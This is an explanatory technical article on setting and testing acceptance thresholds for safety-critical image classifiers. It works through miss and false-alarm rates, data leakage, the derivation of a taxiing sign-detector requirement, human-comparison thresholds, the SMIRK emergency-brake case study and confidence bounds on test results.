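# Deciding whether an image classifier is accurate enough for safety use: acceptance thresholds, retraining and explainability checks

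## What has to be decided, by whom and in what order

An image classifier is a computer program that labels pictures, for example as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Engineers train it by running it on many images that people have already labelled and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the existing ones. Carmakers use classifiers to find people and road signs, and hospitals use them to look for disease in scans. All classifiers make some mistakes. Before one is allowed to help brake a car, warn a pilot or screen a patient, somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, then test whether the classifier stays within that limit. The limit, set before the test, is called the acceptance threshold.

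### From scores to errors

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. One frame of high-definition video, with three colour values for each pixel, is about 6.2 million numbers. The classifier then computes a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for each possible label.

An object detector also locates what it finds. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide its work into two steps, drawing a rectangle around each object and then labelling the contents of each rectangle. Either step can fail. The detector may miss a stop sign, so the car enters a junction at speed. It may also label a sign correctly but locate it wrongly, so the car brakes on a motorway for a sign meant only for exiting traffic.

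Developers choose a score cut-off, and the system reports an object only if its score is above that value. A lower cut-off catches more of the faint and half-hidden pedestrians, but it also causes the system to report more lamp posts as pedestrians. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, an undated interview published by a company that sells certification, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala warns that a network can output a high probability when confidence should be low.

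Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian classifier at three cut-offs on 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian. The figures below are invented. The last row is for a program that never reports a pedestrian.

| Score cut-off | Pedestrian images reported | Pedestrian images missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 990 | 90.1% | 2% | 9% |
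| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 97.9% | 10% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 99.5% | 30% | 78% |
| Never reports | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100% | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. At a cut-off of 0.5, it gets 90 pedestrian images and 9,702 empty ones right, or 97.9% of the 10,000. The miss rate is the share of pedestrian images in which it fails to report the pedestrian, here 10 in 100. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 90%. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there, and there are 198 of these, or about 0.02 per image. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 90 out of 288, or 31%.

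Accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Empty images outnumber those with pedestrians by 99 to 1, so they largely determine the accuracy figure. A program that never reports a pedestrian is 99% accurate, which is higher than two of the three working versions, but it misses every pedestrian. Moving the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.8 raises accuracy by nine percentage points but increases the number of missed pedestrians from 2 to 30.

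Precision also depends on the share of images that contain a pedestrian. If half of the 10,000 did, the classifier in the second row would have a precision of 98% instead of 31%, even though it still missed 10% of pedestrians and flagged 2% of empty images by mistake. For this reason, a safety requirement usually needs at least two numbers, one for misses and one for false alarms. False alarms matter because a car that stops for a nonexistent sign risks being hit from behind.

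A low overall miss rate can hide a high one under particular conditions. In the UL Solutions interview, Madala gives the example of a pedestrian model whose 95% accuracy combines results for every age group and style of clothing. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of the 1,000 test images that show pedestrians, a miss rate of 5%. If all 50 misses are among the 100 images taken at night, the miss rate at night is 50%. To find such differences, testers have to count errors separately for each slice, which is a subset of the test images that share a condition such as night.

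### From errors to harm

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a junction without slowing down. One wrong output from a classifier may not produce a hazard. A car's camera takes many frames of the same stop sign as the car approaches, and the braking software can combine them. Paterson and colleagues take this into account in an example requirement that the detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.

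Converting a tolerable number of accidents into a required accuracy, such as 95%, is the least settled step, and Madala calls it an open question. Aviation has minimum performance standards for particular functions, but according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) they do not address machine learning.

Any such figure holds only for stated operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds, weather and users for which the manufacturer intends the system. The standards call these conditions the operational design domain. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes them for a traffic-sign detector using a deliberately short list: four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, three for daylight, three for how much of the sign is covered and three for damage to it. These make 1,728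 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 types of sign, while the example's data set holds about 52,000 images. Some combinations will never occur on a road, but there are so many that nobody tests them all.

The developer's organisation sets out its reasons for thinking the system safe in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The evidence includes test results and the reasons for believing that the test images resemble what the camera will see. The nuclear industry, air-traffic control and makers of medical devices used safety cases before machine learning arrived.

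### Three sets of images

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They train the classifier on the training data, then compare candidate versions on the development test data and change whatever did badly. They use the final test set only after choosing the version they want to release, and only to judge whether that version meets the acceptance threshold.

The data are divided because each use of an image makes it slightly less reliable as evidence. A classifier can fit the peculiarities of its training images so closely that its results on them are almost no guide to how it will perform on new ones. Developers don't train on the development test data, but if they keep the version that scores best on those data, they will tend to keep one that happens to suit those particular images.

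In Hawkins's example, the developers set aside 20% of the images of each sign for their own testing, and people from outside the development team create the final test set. The outside team adds images at the extremes of the operating conditions, such as a partly covered sign in fog and low light. These images help expose weaknesses, but with them included, the miss rate on the test set is not an estimate of the miss rate on an ordinary drive. A tester who wants to find weaknesses and also estimate the ordinary miss rate needs to keep the added images separate.

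The sets can easily overlap by accident. A camera on a moving car takes nearly the same picture many times a second, so a random split puts near-copies in both sets, which makes the test result too high. Engineers call this data leakage. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten practitioners at one carmaker about it. One engineer had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another had found that drives through the same place in opposite directions had been put in different sets.

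All six interviewees who prepare data or build and test models had encountered leakage, at work or in personal and academic projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers said they never had. The six worried about duplicates in the test data, while the other four worried about whether the images covered every relevant situation. A final test set needs to be checked for both problems. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said it was discovered in a feasibility study or pilot, well before production, and that a suspiciously good result was one of the warning signs. This is somewhat reassuring, although interviewees could only recall leaks that someone had noticed.

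### Who takes part, and what they want to know

The machine-learning developer wants to know which images the classifier gets wrong and whether the next version will do better. The safety engineer considers the vehicle or clinic where the classifier will be used, and asks how often each kind of error would lead to harm and what else in the system would catch it. An independent assessor asks whether the evidence supports the claim made for the classifier and whether the developers could have tuned it to the test. The regulator asks whether the product may go into use, under what limits, and who is responsible for it afterwards.

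How accurate the classifier must be also depends on the people who use it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that in cancer screening, the requirement depends on how closely a clinician checks the classifier's output. A second reader who looks at every scan independently can catch some of the misses, but one who has come to trust the classifier will catch fewer.

Outsiders can't easily learn how these people agree on a number, because firms treat their targets as confidential. Interview studies give a partial view. For the most recent one on perception systems, *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They conclude that accuracy thresholds and acceptance criteria go out of date as developers retrain models and change sensors, and that these updates create a backlog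 of validation work. The remarks they quote are more general. The closest is from a software engineer, who said that risk scores change as the methods of analysis change and that testing has to follow.

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), an older study, shows how hard it is to set a numerical target. It reports seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies. One participant started from a goal for the whole car, no more than one collision in a billion hours, and broke it down into requirements for each part. Others doubted that this works for the parts that use machine learning. One wondered whether a recall of 100% with a precision of only 50% would be "good enough", and had no answer. Another expected to start with rough requirements and find out through road testing how the car should behave. That is a weak basis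 for acceptance, though it may be a sensible way to develop a car, because a limit set after seeing the results can be chosen so that the system passes.

Researchers from Gothenburg's universities took part in all three car studies, and two of the three recruited mainly in the Swedish industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) reports a similar result outside the car industry, in a case study of a public-sector system that classifies citizens' proposals. It found no shared numerical threshold for accepting the classification, although the project's documents held 61 criteria, mostly technical measures and operational checks. People relied on judgement to decide, and their reasons went largely unrecorded. That system was not safety-critical, and carmakers may well keep better records.

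Developers also look for reassurance beyond error counts. One tool is the attribution map, which scores how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to an output. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), a study based on 15 expert interviews, describes such explanation methods as a plausibility check for developers. Many of the experts were critical of using them to win end users' trust.

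### The published guidance

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known to engineers as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, deals with hazards from a function that works as designed but not well enough. For example, a camera and its software may run without fault and still miss a pedestrian because the training data held too few people in dark coats. The standard's aim is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings, whether in specification or performance. Its scope, as set out in the Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, includes misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, but excludes cyberattacks and faults that ISO 26262 already covers.

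ISO/PAS 8800 applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Hawkins explains that it requires developers to trace each safety requirement on the AI system to its source, manage their data sets through a defined life cycle, and give every test case a pass/fail criterion. If the system meets its requirements under only some of its operating conditions, developers must report this to the people responsible for the rest of the vehicle, who can then restrict its use or add another safeguard.

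AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component. It has six stages. Engineers first establish what the component does in the system and which safety requirements it must meet. They translate these into measurable requirements for the model, then specify and collect the data. Next they train candidate models and select one, verify it on data independent of development, and test it inside the complete system. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one. AMLAS does not set the tolerable level of risk, which has to come from domain experts or regulation. Hawkins is also an author of AMLAS, and his example for ISO/PAS 8800 uses the same stop signs and nearly the same numbers, so the two documents do not independently confirm each other.

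### The order of the steps

For a single classifier, the work runs as follows.

1. Safety engineers work back from the hazards to an acceptance threshold for each kind of error, under stated operating conditions, before anyone opens the final test set.
2. Testers from outside the development team run the chosen version on that set and count its errors, overall and by slice.
3. If it fails, the developers study the errors, add data, retrain and test again. This cycle is the retraining loop.
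4. Developers use attribution maps to check whether the classifier responds to the object itself or to a spurious feature, something that goes with the label in the data but is no part of its meaning, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.
5. The assessor examines the safety case, and whoever has the authority to release the system decides whether to do so and with what restrictions.
6. The operator watches for errors in use, and reopens the decision if they exceed the threshold or the operating conditions change.

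## Setting the acceptance threshold

People who drive cars or read scans rarely have to meet a stated miss rate. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that society may accept qualitative standards as long as an accountable person, such as a qualified driver or clinician, interprets them. When a classifier takes over the task, its developers have to turn those standards into a number during design.

AMLAS lists three sources of criteria for acceptable risk: the performance of an existing system, which the new one must match or beat; standards for safety-critical systems; and the judgement of people who know the setting, which may rest on physics, law and ethics, experience, or the record of failures in similar systems. None of these gives a miss rate directly. To get one, engineers can derive it from a tolerable rate of harm, measure how well people or an existing system do the same task, or adopt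 a figure someone else has used.

### Working down from a tolerable rate of harm

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai derives a miss rate for a system that warns an aircraft's crew if they approach a No Entry sign while taxiing. The system uses a forward-facing camera to detect the signs.

The derivation begins with the harm a failed warning could cause. The aircraft may enter a taxiway in the wrong direction or stray onto a road. The pilots already watch for signs, so the system is an extra layer of protection, and its failure counts as "minor" on aviation's severity scale, meaning a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers then use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole, to give each part its share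 of that allowance. The sign detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai keeps this figure from an earlier study of the same system, which halved it to allow for an average of two signs per flight. The target is therefore 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

The detector processes several images of each sign. It has to recognise the sign from no more than 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the detector processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the detector reports it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order.

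Suppose every image has the same miss rate, p, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of failure then follows from the binomial formula:

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. There are 792 ways to get exactly 7 misses, so at a miss rate of 10% the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The other five terms together add about 0.3 in 100,000.

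| Miss rate per image | Failures per 100,000 encounters with a sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 12.4% | 20 (the target) |
| 20% | 390 |

Failures reach the target's limit when the detector's miss rate is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, where failures are a quarter of that limit. The margin is smaller than it sounds, because doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% multiplies failures by almost 80.

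The acceptable miss rate also depends on the rule for confirming a sign. If the software required five detections out of 12, the same formula would allow a miss rate of about 17%, compared with about 8% if it required seven. A laxer rule also makes it easier for a few mistaken detections to set off a false warning, but Pai's calculation covers only encounters where a sign is present. He acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms and confusions between signs.

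Deriving the 10% limit this way lets anyone who disputes it see which step they disagree with. Engineers can recompute the limit if the airport raises the taxiing speed or a new camera supplies fewer images. They would have to start the derivation again if the system braked by itself, because the "minor" rating depends on a pilot who is watching for signs. The system can brake by itself, but Pai leaves this out of the analysis.

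The main weakness is that each step adds an assumption, and the result can look more certain than any of them. The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 hours is a convention. Small later choices also affect the result. The earlier study used a five-detection rule and the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial, and permitted a miss rate of 19%. Pai considers its justification weak. By the binomial formula, a 19% miss rate under the five-detection rule gives about 4 failures in 10,000, twice the target.

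One can also question whether a learned component should have a failure probability at all. Aviation engineers set numerical targets for hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. For software they ask for rigorous development instead, because a program with a mistake repeats it every time it gets the same input. A trained network is just as repeatable. Pai argues that a failure probability still makes sense because the inputs arrive with some frequency, and so the wrong outputs do too. This seems right, but it makes the miss rate depend on the operating conditions as much as on the network, so the same detector has a different miss rate at an airport with faded signs.

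Car engineers have worked on the same problem but have not solved it. Burton and colleagues, whose work on pedestrian detection Pai reviews, write the requirement as a contract that guarantees a certain performance from the classifier as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. They later added a way to account for uncertainty in checking the contract. According to Pai, this work does not explain how to obtain the target values.

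### When the images fail together

The 12 images all show the same sign and are taken within about a second, so faded paint or a low sun behind the sign may well cause the detector to miss it in every image. The binomial formula ignores this because it treats the images as independent. If the detector always missed the sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean failure in 10% of encounters, which is 500 times the target.

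Image failures are probably neither fully independent nor fully dependent, but the target is not met even if they are only mildly dependent. In the table, the miss rate stays at 10% and the images fail in blocks.

| How the 12 images fail | Failures per 100,000 encounters | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 5 | a quarter |
| In pairs | 127 | 6 times |
| In threes | 370 | 18 times |
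| All together | 10,000 | 500 times |

A few hard signs can also push the failure rate above the target, even when the overall miss rate meets the requirement. Suppose the detector misses 5% of images at 99 signs out of 100, and 60% at the other one. Its overall miss rate is 5.6%, well within the requirement. But at the hard sign, it misses seven or more of the 12 images about two times in three. The detector therefore fails in roughly 67 of 10,000 encounters, 33 times the target, and nearly all of these failures are at the hard sign.

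Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series, so the condition of independence does not hold. He gives two reasons for keeping the assumption: the requirements meet the target by construction, because he derived them from it mathematically, and he uses the formula only to define the requirements. Engineers must verify the detector on realistic sequences in which the images depend on each other, and they may not use the formula to infer that the system is safe.

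The first reason is weak because the requirements meet the target by construction only in a model that assumes independence. The table shows how far they can miss the target when that assumption fails. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between the best case, where the detector is always right, and the worst, where it is always wrong. That is true, but real behaviour can be worse than random.

The second reason is better, because one of Pai's requirements is the original target of fewer than 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. A team that tested this directly, on whole encounters with real signs, would catch failures that occur together, though it would need many thousands of encounters. In that case, developers can use the 10% figure as a rough design goal for the network, but it should not be the acceptance threshold on its own. A safer specification would also limit failed encounters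 and the miss rate in each condition where images are likely to fail together, such as low sun or worn paint.

### Comparing with people or an existing system

Setting the threshold by comparison with an accepted risk avoids having to decide how much harm is tolerable. If the public already accepts the risk from human drivers, or from an earlier braking system, a classifier that does no worse should also be acceptable. In cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues expect requirements on correct and false diagnoses to take account of how well human experts do the same task. This approach is easy to explain to outsiders and doesn't need a fault tree.

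Human performance still has to be measured. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, developed a way to do this for images degraded by weather, optics or a poor signal. Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the classifier's either.

They first built a common scale for image changes as different as blur and frost, using existing formulas that estimate how much visible information an image has lost. The scale runs from 0, for a change that people can't see or that improves the image, to 1. They then took 50 such changes from two software collections, checked them against a list of known hazards in computer vision, and picked eight, including frost, defocus blur, low contrast and noise.

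About 2,000 people took part online. Each saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. In total, they made 40,000 judgements of altered photographs and 40,000 of the originals. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues looked for the limit, the point on the scale at which people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, the limit was 0.48 for random shifts of colour, 0.77 for contrast, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller and blurrier images, the limit for frost was 0.61, so the limits hold only for the kind of image on which they were measured.

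To test the classifier, a program alters images at random within these limits of what people tolerate, then compares the classifier's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals. To pass, the classifier must do at least as well on the altered images, with 95% confidence. A second requirement concerns how often the classifier gives an altered image the same label as the original, whether or not that label is right. Checking this takes little work because nobody has to label the images. Networks can rank differently on the two requirements, as with one that ranked first of six for accuracy under noise but fifth for giving altered images the same labels as the originals.

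None of the 13 networks met the requirements, but the pass mark was extremely strict. ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.53% of the original photographs correctly and 99.08% of those with added noise, a drop of 0.45 percentage points. The estimated drop had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass at 95% confidence, the network would therefore have had to score a full point better on the noisy images than on the originals, which would require an accuracy above 100%. The size of the drop is more informative than whether a network passed. Most of the networks tested on ImageNet photographs lost less than half a point, while one tested on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

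Later work by the same group is consistent with this. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 kinds of image corruption, from the untouched image to complete distortion. They found a larger gap in robustness between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown. Some corruptions also affected people in much the same way as each other, so fewer human experiments could be needed.

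An acceptance threshold of "no worse than a human" leaves much undefined. Hu and colleagues compare each network with its own performance on clean images, so the requirement limits how much performance may fall but sets no minimum. In their example, a network that classifies one in three images correctly passes because it does equally well after the images are changed. Their accuracy figure also combines misses and false alarms, so a network could keep its accuracy while missing more cars.

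The choice of people for the comparison also matters. Online volunteers who see each image for a fifth of a second are a fair match for a network that processes one frame, but a poor stand-in for a driver, who watches a moving scene for several seconds and knows where pedestrians tend to appear. In medicine, it is hard even to agree on the right answers. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a network's errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when three retinal specialists settled the correct diagnoses by adjudication rather than by majority vote. Whether a network outperforms doctors could therefore depend on who decides the correct diagnoses.

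An average error rate also doesn't show whether different drivers or cars make the same errors. A thousand drivers who each miss one pedestrian in a thousand will mostly miss different ones, while a thousand cars with the same network will tend to miss the same ones. Where a person stays in charge, as with a warning system, the relevant comparison is between the person alone and the person with the system, so testing the classifier alone is not enough.

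Comparing the classifier with an existing machine avoids some of these difficulties, since engineers can run both on the same images. The comparison requires a machine that has a known safety record and does a similar job. It also passes on that machine's faults if nobody has examined them.

### Borrowing a number

Following precedent is the quickest way to set a threshold. If the figure comes from a system with a long record of safe use in similar conditions, that record is evidence for it. Using the same figure also lets people compare projects. The danger is that people copy the figure from one document to the next without recording where it came from.

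SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, illustrates this well because its makers published everything. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which was built to demonstrate a complete safety case for a learned component, following AMLAS. The operating conditions are deliberately easy, with a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a detector based on the YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, called a safety cage, rejects images that look unlike the training data. The car brakes if the detector finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image.

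The team set six performance requirements:

1. The detector identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
2. Its miss rate within 50 metres is at most 7%.
3. It produces false alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
4. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
5. It places the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
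6. It processes at least ten images a second.

Borg and colleagues state that they reused the 93% from Example 7 in AMLAS, which became the first acceptance threshold in their safety case. In that example, Hawkins and colleagues turn a general requirement about people near a crossing into measurable ones, including one that the component should identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". They give no reason for the figure, and the introduction to AMLAS explains that its examples serve only to clarify and illustrate.

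Borg and colleagues say where the 93% threshold came from, and they report validating it in a feasibility study and later in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector is able to reach 93%, but not that a 7% error rate is tolerable. The detector in the system tests also did much better than 93%, so those tests provide little evidence about a detector that only just passes.

The requirements are not as consistent with each other as derived figures would be. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of images would miss two or more out of five in about 4% of sequences, but the fourth requirement allows only 1%. Meeting it would require a miss rate of no more than about 3.3%. The fourth requirement is therefore the strict one, and a detector could satisfy the first two and still fail it.

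### How SMIRK did against its thresholds

Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images, using human figures and objects that were not in its training data. The table gives the first four results as Borg and colleagues calculate them, with and without the safety cage.

| Requirement | Acceptance threshold | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
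| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest error in position was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, which is about 19 images a second. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, but it hit two who had started only 15 and 20 metres away. It never braked for a cone, cube, pyramid or sphere.

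Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the fourth result depends on which limit applies. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. The result was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. The discrepancy may be a slip, but with two possible thresholds, it is unclear whether the system passes.

The first result is also odd because the calculation divides the number of correctly detected pedestrians by all images within 80 metres, including the 3.7% that contain no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%, and if 8% of the images had been empty, it would have failed. SMIRK with its safety cage found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that show one. A requirement has to specify the denominator of its percentage, because the word "accuracy" doesn't.

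The fourth row also suggests that images do not fail independently. The detector alone missed 0.14% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. With the safety cage, the expected figure is about 0.4% and the actual figure was 2.3%. Some of this clustering is deliberate, because once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images. The images show simulated pedestrians rather than airport signs, but the results suggest that a formula like Pai's can be wrong by a large factor.

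The detector performed worse on some slices of the data than it did overall. Before the cage was added, it missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, and with the cage it missed 22%. Both figures are far above 7%, although the overall miss rate within 50 metres was below 4%. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour. They also examine the results for children, the slice that caused the most trouble, and find that most of the errors occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the range that the requirements cover.

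Their tables suggest a worse problem closer to the car. The safety cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 13 involved the woman in the test set, 203 the child, and 2,546 the only adult man, a construction worker. The training images had shown two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the cage may have treated the worker's appearance as unfamiliar. Each test pedestrian walked the same routes, so each should appear in about 29,000 images within 50 metres. On that basis, the system missed the construction worker about 9% of the time at close range, which exceeds the 7% limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2% passes because the lower rates for the woman and child bring down the average.

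SMIRK separately requires the detector to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but sets no numerical limit for this. If the 7% limit had applied to each slice, the system would have failed, and the developers would have known to collect images of people in work clothes. Developers should therefore specify which slices an acceptance threshold applies to before the test.

### Two hazards and one score cut-off

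The safety cage rejected so many real pedestrians because it was designed to prevent false alarms. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, which differ in severity and in controllability, the engineering term for how much the driver can do to prevent harm. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high because the pedestrian may well die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes when no pedestrian is there, the severity is somewhat lower, though the result could still be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

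A single score cut-off determines both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so the team had to decide which to set first, and they chose the false-alarm rate. Using 27,843 images held back from training, they looked for a cut-off that would keep false alarms to 0.1% of images, and settled on 0.448. That cut-off then determined the miss rate.

The cut-off did not work as well on new data. False alarms occurred in 0.42% of images in the developers' own test and 0.21% in the independent one, between two and four times the limit. Cones and spheres in the first test and pyramids in the second caused some of these. The safety cage reduced false alarms to 0.015%, far below the limit, but raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. Because the borrowed limit for misses was 7%, nobody had to justify this eighteenfold increase. With a limit of 1%, the team would have had to improve the cage.

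The false-alarm figure overstates the hazard. The team counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true rectangles overlapped by at least half of their combined area. A rectangle around only part of a child therefore counted as a false alarm, although braking would have been the right response. Most of the false alarms that remained with the cage in place were of this kind. A limit on needless braking would have to be based on how often the whole system brakes needlessly in tests.

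Controllability may also be given too much weight. An emergency brake matters most when the driver hasn't reacted, which is when it is least safe to assume that the driver will deal with a missed pedestrian. The assumption is even weaker if the driver has come to rely on the system.

To choose a cut-off, a developer can decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each miss avoided. At cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the earlier invented classifier missed 2, 10 and 30 pedestrians and raised 990, 198 and 20 false alarms. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 avoids 20 misses and adds 178 false alarms, about 9 for each miss avoided. Lowering it further to 0.2 avoids 8 more misses and adds 792 false alarms, or 99 for each miss avoided. So 0.5 is the best of the three for anyone who considers a miss between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. These ratios depend on how common pedestrians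 are. If they appear on the road a tenth as often as in the test images, each miss avoided adds about ten times as many false alarms.

Few teams will agree on an exact ratio, but a rough one is enough to rule out some cut-offs. Choosing a ratio also requires safety engineers to discuss it with developers, who might otherwise keep the software's default cut-off.

### The measure used to choose a model

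Developers make a similar trade-off earlier, when they choose which version of a network to keep. Training produces many versions, and the software ranks them by a single measure. One of the main lessons Borg and colleagues report is that this measure builds in essential trade-offs, and that the whole team needs to agree on it.

YOLOv5's default measure combines two forms of average precision, which summarises how precise a detector is at different levels of recall. The first, weighted 10%, counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true rectangles overlap by at least half. The second, weighted 90%, is the mean over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. A version that draws tight rectangles can therefore score higher than one that finds more pedestrians.

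Suppose version A scores 0.98 when half overlap is enough and 0.60 on the stricter mean, while version B scores 0.95 and 0.70. The default measure gives A 0.638 and B 0.725, so the software keeps B. For an emergency brake that is probably the wrong choice, since the car has to stop whether or not the rectangle fits closely. A would win on the half-overlap score alone. Borg and colleagues used only that score because it is simple to interpret. They note that a team could also include performance for particular groups or sizes of pedestrian, but the measure would then be harder to understand.

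Their simpler measure still doesn't account for the difference in harm between a miss and a false alarm. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. They also point out that errors of the same kind can differ in harm. Their example is that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, but a plain error count scores them the same. A team that cares about such differences in harm has to build them into the measure before training, or the software may discard the safer version before anyone tests it.

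## Showing on test images that the threshold is met

A final test set is only a small sample of the kind of images a classifier will process in use, so the miss rate measured on it is an estimate. A second test set of the same size, collected the same way, would give a slightly different rate. Before accepting the classifier, an assessor needs to know how high the true miss rate could plausibly be.

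### The upper confidence bound

Suppose the acceptance threshold is a miss rate of 7%, and a detector misses the pedestrian in 60 of 1,000 test images that show one. Its measured miss rate is 6%, which meets the threshold. But a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 7% would miss 60 or fewer about 12% of the time, because some test sets happen to contain slightly easier images.

Testers allow for this by calculating an upper confidence bound. The one-sided 95% bound is the miss rate p at which a result this good, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. For 60 misses in 1,000 independent images, it is the solution of:

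Σ C(1000, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = 60

The upper bound on the miss rate is about 7.4%, so the test does not show whether the detector meets the limit. If testers always use this method, the true miss rate will be above their bound in at most one test in 20.

To pass at 7%, the detector could miss no more than 56 of the 1,000 images. A detector with a true miss rate of 6% would pass only about a third of the time. If the measured rate stayed at 6%, the bound would fall below 7% with a little over 1,800 images, but a four-in-five chance of passing would take about 4,000. The alternative to testing on more images is to build a detector with a true miss rate well below 7%.

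Only images that contain a pedestrian count towards the miss rate. The invented test set in the first section had 10,000 images but only 100 pedestrians, and 10 misses in 100 give an upper bound of 16% on the miss rate. The other 9,900 images help estimate the false alarm rate.

### Tests without a single error

The calculation is simpler if the detector makes no errors at all. With a true miss rate of p, the probability of no misses in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of images needed:

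n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 test images with no misses, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Engineers often remember this as three divided by the limit. For the 1 in 1,000 limit, allowing one miss raises the number of images needed to about 4,700, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. Testers have to fix the number of allowed misses in advance, because if they keep adding images until the result meets the limit, they will pass too many detectors.

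A test that allows no errors is hard to pass. A detector that misses 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 images without a miss.

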